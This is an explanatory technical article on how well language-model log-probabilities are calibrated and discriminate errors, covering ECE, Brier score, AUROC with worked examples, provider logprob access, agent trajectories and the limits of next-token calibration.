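# Calibration of language model token probabilities, and how well log-probabilities predict errors in agent tasks

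## Log-probabilities, calibration and discrimination

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Chatbots and coding assistants write one token at a time, repeating this prediction for each. Some companies that sell access to models return these probabilities, as logarithms, along with the text.

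Language models make mistakes, often with nobody checking, and a probability attached to each output could warn of them. How useful that warning is depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the outputs are correct, so about 80% of the outputs given a probability of 80% should be correct. They discriminate well if correct outputs tend to get higher probabilities than incorrect ones, regardless of the exact values. Statisticians studied both properties long before language models existed, largely for weather forecasting, and today's measures come from that work.

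### From scores to probabilities

At each position in a text the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, a paper on models that call software tools, write this last stage as a multiplication: the model's internal vector for the position, times a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, gives one logit per token. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

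$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The order of the tokens stays the same. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top token, so "temperature 0" is shorthand for always choosing that token.

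So the percentage on a token is partly a matter of settings. The same logits give 66.5% or 86.7% depending on $T$, and nothing in the formula ties either figure to the chance that the token is right. (Engineers exploit this freedom in temperature scaling, a repair that picks $T$ on labelled examples so that confidence matches accuracy.)

The system then either samples a token according to these probabilities or picks the most probable one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token's probability is therefore conditional on the tokens before it, including those the model generated.

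### Reading a logprob

A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a token. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so logprobs are negative, or zero for a token with probability 1. Exponentiating a logprob gives the original probability, $p = e^{\text{logprob}}$.

| Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| −0.105 | 90% |
| −0.693 | 50% |
| −2.303 | 10% |
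| −4.605 | 1% |
| −6.908 | 0.1% |

Each drop of 2.303 in log-probability divides the probability by ten. In an example from Dong's (2025) developer guide, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a model labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which convert to probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

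Most answers run to more than one token. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $m$ the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, which is one reason for working with logprobs at all. Long outputs get tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and fifty have 0.5%. A common correction, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, is to take $p(y \mid x)^{1/m}$, the geometric mean per token, which is 90% in both cases. Whoever uses logprobs thus has to choose how to boil many of them down to one logprob score. The mean, the minimum and the sum are all candidates,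 and they can rank the same outputs differently.

A high probability on an answer is not by itself evidence that the answer is right. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for its customers, has a model judge whether an article about Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer various questions. For two questions that the article only partly covers, the model answered "False" to one with a probability of 99.14% and "True" to the other with 99.59%. The tutorial concludes that the probability measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct. Measuring how probability relates to correctness requires many outputs and a record of which were right.

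### Agents, steps and trajectories

An agent is a language model that works on a task over several rounds with tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) formalizes this as a policy that maps the history so far to the next action, and an environment that executes the action and returns an observation. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. A trajectory is the whole run, from the task to the finish.

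τ-bench is a simulated customer-service desk, and one of two benchmarks on which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents. There a step might be a query for a customer's booking and the record that comes back. The trajectory is the entire exchange, up to the refund or the refusal.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* attaches a list of token logprobs to each action, so a trajectory of twenty steps contains twenty lists of varying length. The text that tools return has no such list, because the model didn't write it.

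Correctness can also be judged for the whole trajectory or for each step. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write $Y$ for the success of the trajectory, as defined by the task, and $Y_t$ for the success of step $t$. Steps are often hard to label, because whether a query was the right one may depend on what happens five steps later. Good calibration on every step does not guarantee good calibration on the trajectory.

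### Calibration

Let $c$ be the confidence attached to an output, a number between 0 and 1. It can come from logprobs, or it can be stated confidence, a probability the model writes out when someone asks how sure it is. Let $Y$ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not. The confidence is calibrated, in the definition Lin and colleagues give, if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the confidence takes. This is a property of a collection of outputs. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates it with ten predictions at a confidence of 0.7. If seven are correct, calibration over the ten is perfect, although each correct prediction misses its label by 0.3 and each incorrect one by 0.7. A single prediction can match its label exactly only at a confidence of 0 or 1.

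Measuring calibration requires a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each output, and most benchmarks already supply both. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It groups outputs into bins of similar confidence and plots one point per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct outputs on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Lane recommends placing each point at its bin's mean confidence rather than the bin's centre, because outputs can cluster near one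 edge.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\bigr|$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of outputs, $B$ is the number of bins, and $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$. The share of correct outputs in that bin is $\bar{y}_b$, and their mean confidence is $\bar{c}_b$. The formula estimates the true ECE, which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines without bins as the expected value of $|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c] - c|$ over all the outputs a system might produce.

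Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty carry a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are right, which is 80%. Forty carry a confidence of 0.60, and 16 of those are right, which is 40%. The reliability diagram has two points, both below the diagonal: one at 0.95 across and 0.80 up, the other at 0.60 across and 0.40 up. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.20, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.17.$$

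On average, confidence runs 17 percentage points ahead of accuracy.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, the 48 right answers at 0.95 contribute $0.05^2$ each to the total squared error, and the 12 wrong answers contribute $0.95^2$ each. At 0.60, the 16 right answers contribute $0.40^2$ each and the 24 wrong answers contribute $0.60^2$ each. The total is 22.15, which divided by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of about 0.22.

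The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule: its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, so shading the number up or down never pays. It also combines calibration with discrimination, and Lane sets out how it splits into three terms:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.0295. Resolution is the mean squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 0.64, here 0.0384. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, the overall share of successes, and equals $0.64 \times 0.36 = 0.2304$. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.2215, which matches the Brier score.

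The uncertainty term can make comparisons of Brier scores across tasks misleading. On a benchmark where a model is right 95% of the time, a constant guess of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475. That looks far better than a score of 0.22, even though the constant guess gives no information about which answers are wrong.

### Discrimination

The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half:

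$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get higher scores than correct ones.

Of the 100 answers, 64 are right and 36 are wrong, which makes 2,304 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence (0.95 against 0.60) in 1,152 pairs (48 × 24), the two are tied in 960, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 192. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (1,152 + 480) / 2,304, or about 0.71.

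The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve gives the same figure. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes the curve as a plot of the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of incorrect outputs accepted, where an output is accepted if it scores at or above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.95 accepts 48 of the 64 correct answers (75%) and 12 of the 36 incorrect ones (33%). Connecting that point to the origin and to the top right corner with straight lines gives an area of 0.71 under the lines.

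Rabanser and colleagues print a formula that counts only strict wins, not ties. Applied literally, it would give the example a score of 0.50 and a constant guess a score of 0. The treatment of ties hardly matters for sums or means of logprobs, because exact ties are rare, but it matters a good deal for stated confidence, where models repeat a few round numbers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves that order, such as halving every score or converting logprobs to probabilities, leaves it unchanged. AUROC can therefore be computed for raw logprob scores, even though a value such as −37 is not a probability. ECE and the Brier score require numbers between 0 and 1 that are meant as probabilities of success.

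### How the two properties come apart

Changing the confidences in the example from 0.95 to 0.80 and from 0.60 to 0.40 makes confidence equal accuracy in both groups. ECE falls to 0, and the Brier score falls to 0.19 because the reliability term vanishes. AUROC stays at 0.71 because the ranking of the answers is unchanged. Giving every answer the base rate of 0.64 as its confidence also makes ECE 0, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because every pair is tied.

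| Confidence given to the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for sixty, 0.60 for forty | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 for sixty, 0.40 for forty | 0 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 0.64 for all | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

A score's calibration therefore doesn't determine how useful it is for finding errors. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 40 of the 100 answers. Using the overconfident labels, the reviewer would check the 40 answers at 0.60 and find 24 of the 36 errors. The constant 0.64 is perfectly calibrated but gives no basis for choosing which answers to check, and a random 40 would contain about 14 errors. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an extreme example of a miscalibrated but useful score, in which confidence is 100% on every correct response and 99% on every incorrect one. AUROC is 1, but if half the responses are wrong, ECE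 is close to 0.5.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less interpretable than calibration and less useful for deployment. That is wrong for the reviewer, who only needs a ranking. Their case is stronger when a system must decide alone whether to act. For the decision to execute a tool call, Subramani and colleagues give 1 point for a correct call and 0 for doing nothing, and deduct $k$ points for an incorrect call. Executing the call then has a higher expected score than doing nothing only if the probability that it is correct exceeds $k/(1+k)$.

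Suppose the system applies that rule to the 100 answers, treating each as a call. If the penalty for an error is 9, the threshold for acting is 0.9. The overconfident labels put sixty calls above it, and acting on them gains 48 and loses 108. With the calibrated labels or the constant guess, no call reaches the threshold, so the system never acts and loses nothing. If the penalty is only 1, the threshold is 0.5. The system then acts only on the better group when it uses the calibrated labels, for a net gain of 36. With the overconfident labels or the constant guess, it acts on every call, for a net gain of 28. The decision therefore needs probabilities that are calibrated and that differ between good calls and bad ones.

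Experiments on agents show the same split, though they used stated confidence instead of logprobs. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, state its probability of eventual success at each step of 201 trajectories on Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents. Most of the stated probabilities were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. The researchers then recalibrated them by fitting a curve that maps stated confidence to observed success. This changed AUROC by 0.010, which is within the noise, but improved the log score (the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome) by 5.67, or 43 standard errors.

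Part of that jump occurs because the log score heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. A failure after a forecast of 0.99 scores −4.6, and one after a forecast of 1 scores minus infinity unless the analyst caps it. A comparison with a constant guess at the base rate is more informative. The stated confidences scored 5.66 below that guess before recalibration and 0.008 above it afterwards. Recalibration corrected the scale of the confidences, but they held almost no information for telling successes from failures.

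Rabanser and colleagues found a similar divergence across model generations. They asked agents built on 15 models to rate their own confidence after finishing each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

Servajean and Servajean point out that how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on how good the model is at the task. Two models may therefore differ in discrimination because one is better at the task, even if they are equally good at assessing their own answers.

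### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE is the most widely reported of these measures and the easiest to misread. Its most serious problem is that giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the base rate of correct answers, yields an ECE of 0. An oracle that assigns 1.0 to every correct output and 0.0 to every incorrect one also has an ECE of 0, so ECE alone cannot distinguish the two.

Binning can also hide errors that better-chosen bins would expose. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin in which half the predictions have a score of 0.35 and half 0.65, while the true probability is 0.5 for all of them. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though every prediction is off by 0.15. In the 100-answer example, pooling both groups into one bin would still show a gap of 0.17, but only because they err in the same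 direction.

Narrower bins reduce the cancellation, but each holds fewer outputs, so the share correct in each bin varies more by chance. Suppose the relabelled scores of 0.80 and 0.40 are exactly right, and the model answers 100 new questions of the same kind. The shares correct will differ from 80% and 40% by a few points by chance, and these differences cannot offset each other because ECE adds up absolute gaps. The expected ECE is about 0.05, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. With confidences spread evenly over ten bins of ten answers each, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.1.

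Wide bins tend to understate miscalibration, and narrow bins tend to overstate it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size. Researchers mostly use 10, 15 or 20 bins out of habit. Lin and colleagues report that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or equal numbers of outputs, can change which method ranks best. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) lists further attempts at correction, including smooth curves in place of bins. Lin and colleagues conclude that none of the corrections makes an arbitrary choice of fixed bins authoritative.

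Lane also notes that ECE can hide large relative errors in the probabilities of rare events. If a system gives a batch of outputs a probability of 0.001 and the true frequency is 0.01, the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap used to calculate ECE is only 0.009.

Agent benchmarks quickly run into the sample-size problem because each trajectory is expensive and yields a single success or failure. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys, which make an agent that solved the task look overconfident. Splitting the remaining 26 tasks into ten bins would leave fewer than three per bin on average. They ran each task five times, but repeated runs add less information than new tasks would.

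## Which providers return log-probabilities, and in what form

Computing any of these measures from logprobs requires a provider that returns them, and fewer do than in 2025. OpenAI returns them only for models that answer without reasoning first, and Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remain the dependable source.

### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, the company's API accepts requests for logprobs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only when "reasoning effort" is set to "none". Reasoning effort controls how many tokens the model uses to work on a problem before it answers, and GPT-5.2's default was "none".

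The newest models offer less logprob support. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the end of logprob support among the changes that came with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove logprob requests at any effort setting other than "none", which implies that they still work at "none" on models that have that setting.

| OpenAI model | Logprobs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes |
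| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only at effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | By implication, only at effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No; neither model has effort "none" |

OpenAI's changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, dated 17 November, doesn't mention logprobs. The entries for the Decisions API, a service launched in October that turns text and images into "typed answers", don't mention logprobs or a probability for each answer, though such a probability would suit the service well.

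Actual behaviour has also differed from the documentation. In March 2026 a developer reported testing four models in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. All four returned the logprob of the chosen token. When the developer requested two or more alternatives at each position, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced a server error, while GPT-5.1 returned up to five. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. The chosen tokens' logprobs are enough to compute a sum, mean or minimum, but comparing a chosen token with its runner-up also requires the alternatives.

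### Google

Google has opened and closed access to log-probabilities several times. Some Gemini 1.5 and early 2.0 models rejected requests for them, and one developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* hit a daily limit after three calls. In July 2025 Dong announced logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, with up to 20 alternatives per token. That October the Gemini API, a separate route to the same models, began rejecting logprobs requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* had seen no announcement, and one of them regained access by switching to Vertex AI.

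Vertex AI then stopped returning logprobs too, at least for newer models. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned them there until spring 2026, when the same requests began to fail with an error, as a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, forum user J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was "This is currently WAI, logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" (WAI means "working as intended"), with no reason given.

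Google's documentation has changed in the same direction. A 2025 copy of *Content generation parameters* has a section on logprobs, but a September 2026 copy of the Japanese version, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, does not. The newer Interactions API has no field for requesting logprobs, as LossFunctionary noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. A reply said this was intentional because the new API gives developers only the single best answer. The older API still works, but new agent features will come only to the new one, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*.

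In its migration guide for Gemini 4, Google tells developers to remove temperature and several other sampling settings. The guide doesn't mention logprobs, so it is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns them.

Users disagree about whether Gemini 2.5 still returns logprobs. One in the spring thread wrote that they had stopped there as well, but J_Kvt later found them working on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google is phasing out the 2.5 models in any case. In September 2026 it limited them to people who had already used them, and on 1 December it announced their deprecation and automatic routing, according to a summary in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

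### Other companies and open-weight models

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) contains the broadest survey. It covers OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Of the endpoints the survey could reach (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider), 23% returned logprobs, with between 5 and 20 values per token. These included every available xAI model and several open-weight families, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. OpenAI and Google changed their logprob support quickly, so a 2025 survey is only a rough guide to what xAI or DeepSeek return now.

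Anthropic's Claude is not among the examples, but the list isn't exhaustive. According to OpenRouter's notes, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two other sampling settings, but the notes don't establish whether it returns logprobs.

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to return log-probabilities. For example, the hosting company EmpirioLabs lists logprobs as a feature on its page for Google's open model *Gemma 4 26B-A4B*. A researcher who runs such a model directly can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary, which none of these APIs returns.

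### Alternatives beyond the top 20

OpenAI's API returns at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of more than 200,000. Those tokens usually hold most of the probability. In Dong's restaurant example, the three returned labels add up to 99%. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) puts the returned tokens at about 0.01% of the distribution, which is right by token count.

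Truncation does no harm to a logprob score computed from the chosen tokens alone. It does affect entropy, a common measure of how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the missing tokens matter. Let $r$ be the total probability of the missing tokens, $p_k$ the smallest of the $k$ returned probabilities, and $V$ the vocabulary size. No missing token can be more probable than $p_k$, so the missing part of the entropy must lie between two bounds:

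$$r \ln\frac{1}{p_k} \;\le\; H_{\text{missing}} \;\le\; r \ln\frac{V-k}{r}$$

When the next token is nearly certain, for example with $r = 0.01$ and $p_k = 0.0005$, the missing entropy is between 0.08 and 0.17, which is small compared with the 0.69 entropy of a fair coin toss. At an open-ended position, with $r = 0.2$ and $p_k = 0.01$, it is between 0.9 and 2.8. Entropy computed from 20 tokens is therefore a fair estimate for short factual answers but a poor one where many continuations are plausible.

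### Reasoning, tool calls and structured output

A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate tokens before its answer, and OpenAI returns no logprobs for either part. Even if a provider returned them for the answer, they would be conditional on one particular chain. The probability of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is an average over all the chains $r$ the model might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

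Suppose 60% of reasoning chains lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and the model then assigns 99% probability to whichever answer the chain reached. The returned logprob corresponds to 99% in every response, although the model answers A only about 60% of the time. Running the model repeatedly would reveal this disagreement, which the logprob from a single run doesn't show.

Log-probabilities obtained by turning reasoning off describe how GPT-6.1 Terra answers immediately. An agent built on the same model would normally run with reasoning on, so these log-probabilities don't describe the model as the agent would use it.

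Tool calls are another gap. In OpenAI's Responses API, developers request log-probabilities with the option "message.output_text.logprobs", which covers message text. Tool calls are a separate type of output, and often the most important one for an agent. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can call tools only through this API.

One developer reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned empty logprob lists whenever they used structured output, which requires the answer to follow a fixed format. Where a provider does return numbers, their meaning depends on whether the software computes them before or after it blocks the tokens that would break the format. For example, a closing bracket with a probability of 5% before blocking has a probability of 100% afterwards if it is the only token the format allows. A score that mixes such tokens with freely chosen ones partly measures the format.

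### Temperature and rounding

Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs as the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature is used for sampling. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their logprobs would be −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The first token's reported probability would be 66.5%, even at temperature 0.

Developers can check whether a provider follows this convention by halving the temperature and comparing the difference between two tokens' logprobs. If the provider applies the temperature before computing logprobs, the difference doubles, because it equals the difference between the tokens' logits divided by the temperature. The check works only where the API accepts a temperature, which rules out Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

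Other sampling settings also make a token's chance of selection differ from the probability its logprob indicates. Under top-p sampling, the system keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. In an example on Google's parameter page, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the total is 0.5, so the system keeps only the first two. At a temperature of 1, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 gives them selection chances of 60% and 40%, double what their logprobs would indicate.

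Rounding in the logits also affects the returned logprobs. Many systems compute in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, BF16 values are 0.125 apart, compared with about 0.016 for FP16, which is also 16-bit, and about 0.000002 for 32-bit FP32. Rounding to BF16 in that range can make two almost equally likely tokens look like 53% and 47%. This error is small compared with the calibration gaps of 15 and 20 points in the 100-answer example.

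In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, also at ICLR 2026, Zhang, Rando and colleagues use this rounding to identify the numerical format of a model's logits. Converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same constant from all of them, so the researchers search for a constant that, when added back, makes every value one that a particular format can represent. With 20 logprobs from one request, they can reliably distinguish FP32, BF16, FP16 and FP8. They found FP32 logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

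Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work that used logprobs to reconstruct prompts and to infer the internal dimensions of proprietary models. These results may be part of why companies withhold logprobs.

Rounding matters more when it changes which token is chosen, because one changed token can change the rest of the text, and all later logprobs are then for a different output. For example, logits of 20.05 and 19.95 both round to 20 in BF16, so the two tokens tie, while in FP16 the first is still higher. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines this effect in systems that always choose the top token. One remedy it tests is to round logits to a coarse grid and break ties by the token's position in the vocabulary.

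### Variation between identical requests

Logprobs can change even when the prompt and the model stay the same. In August 2025 Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the logprob of each candidate next token fluctuated around an average. They say this happens because providers process requests in batches, where the other requests affect the arithmetic, and because successive requests may go to different hardware.

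For a short answer, a developer can average the logprobs over several requests. Averaging is harder for agents, because a small difference can change an action and everything after it.

The averages are stable enough to use for detecting when a provider has changed a model. To test for a change, the researchers send the same one-letter prompt several times in each of two periods and average each token's logprob within each period. The test statistic $S$ is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To judge whether $S$ is large, they pool the responses, randomly split them into two groups many times, and count how often a random split gives a larger value.

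The logprob test was tried on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of further training. It distinguished altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.878 for a method that compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the logprob test may not be more accurate, but it is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14 with logprobs and $332 with the algebra questions.

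The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They detected likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The test doesn't distinguish changes to the model from changes to software or hardware, but any of these could make a developer's earlier recalibration curve inaccurate. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a related test for black-box services that also uses only the first output token.

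### Which models researchers can study

In late 2026, researchers can get logprobs from open-weight models, older proprietary models, or newer proprietary models with reasoning turned off. Most published results on logprobs, including most of those on agents, therefore concern open-weight or older models, and applying them to GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 is extrapolation. Researchers studying the newest proprietary models usually have to ask the models to state their confidence, which is a different signal from logprobs, as Rabanser and colleagues did.

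Access can also end after a study is published. Zhang and colleagues measured the precision of Gemini 2.0, but Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 Flash models in June 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat the measurement on those models.

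## Why a probable answer need not be a correct one

The case for trusting token probabilities starts from how language models learn. It has four steps:

1. Training on next-token prediction minimises log loss.
2. Log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss.
3. A well-trained model is therefore calibrated about the next token.
4. Its probabilities therefore show how likely its answers are to be correct.

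The argument is good as far as the next token. The move from there to correctness fails, except on one kind of question.

### What training gives

Pretraining, the first stage of training, runs a model over a huge collection of text and scores its prediction at every position. The score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next:

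$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the collection. A model with only this training is a base model. Chatbots also go through post-training, which often worsens the calibration that pretraining produces.

Suppose only two tokens can follow a phrase, and the first follows it in 70% of texts. If the model gives the first token a probability of $q$, the expected loss is $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. The loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.61 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.76 at $q = 0.9$, and setting the derivative to zero confirms that the minimum is at $q = 0.7$.

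A model can reach this optimum only if it can represent any set of probabilities, and real models can't. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Points in one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and points in the other between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, a point has a 50% chance of belonging to either class, and elsewhere its class is certain. No S-curve can match these probabilities, so the curve with the lowest log loss is severely miscalibrated.

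They also prove that low loss brings calibration when no relabelling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss further, and that calibrated probabilities always meet this condition. For example, suppose the tokens that a model rates at 80% come next only 70% of the time. Changing every 80% to 70% would cut the expected loss on those predictions from 0.64 to 0.61. A deep network could make this kind of correction with a few extra layers, so extended training should already have found it.

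That last point is a plausibility argument, and it requires low loss on new text as well as on the training text. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets so closely that their loss was much higher on new images than on training images, and they were poorly calibrated. Large language models train on so much text that their loss is nearly the same on new text as on training text. The evidence from base models mostly supports the argument. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 before reinforcement learning, which shows good calibration on multiple-choice questions.

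### Likely text and true text

Next-token calibration measures how well a model's probabilities match what people write. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) states formally that a language model outputs a probability distribution over its vocabulary, not the probability that a statement is valid. If 70% of the texts that complete some sentence repeat a popular misconception, log loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 70%. The model is then perfectly calibrated to the text, but it rates the false completion as more probable than any other.

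Conversely, a token can have a low probability without being wrong. In an example from the same paper, the entropy at two positions corresponds to about 53 and 61 plausible next tokens, so an acceptable token there typically has a probability of around 2%.

Removing every falsehood from the training text would not close the gap. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern a model could learn. They show that a calibrated model must invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in training. The 2025 paper extends this to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

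$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{W}$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration, $N$ the number of training examples, and $W$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers. With a billion examples, 20% of them about people who appear once, the bound is 18.9% minus $\delta$.

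Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. This quantity is the size of the change in log loss when one scales up the probability of every text above a certain threshold, so a large $\delta$ would mean that there was still an easy way to reduce the loss. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it models its training text poorly and has a large $\delta$.

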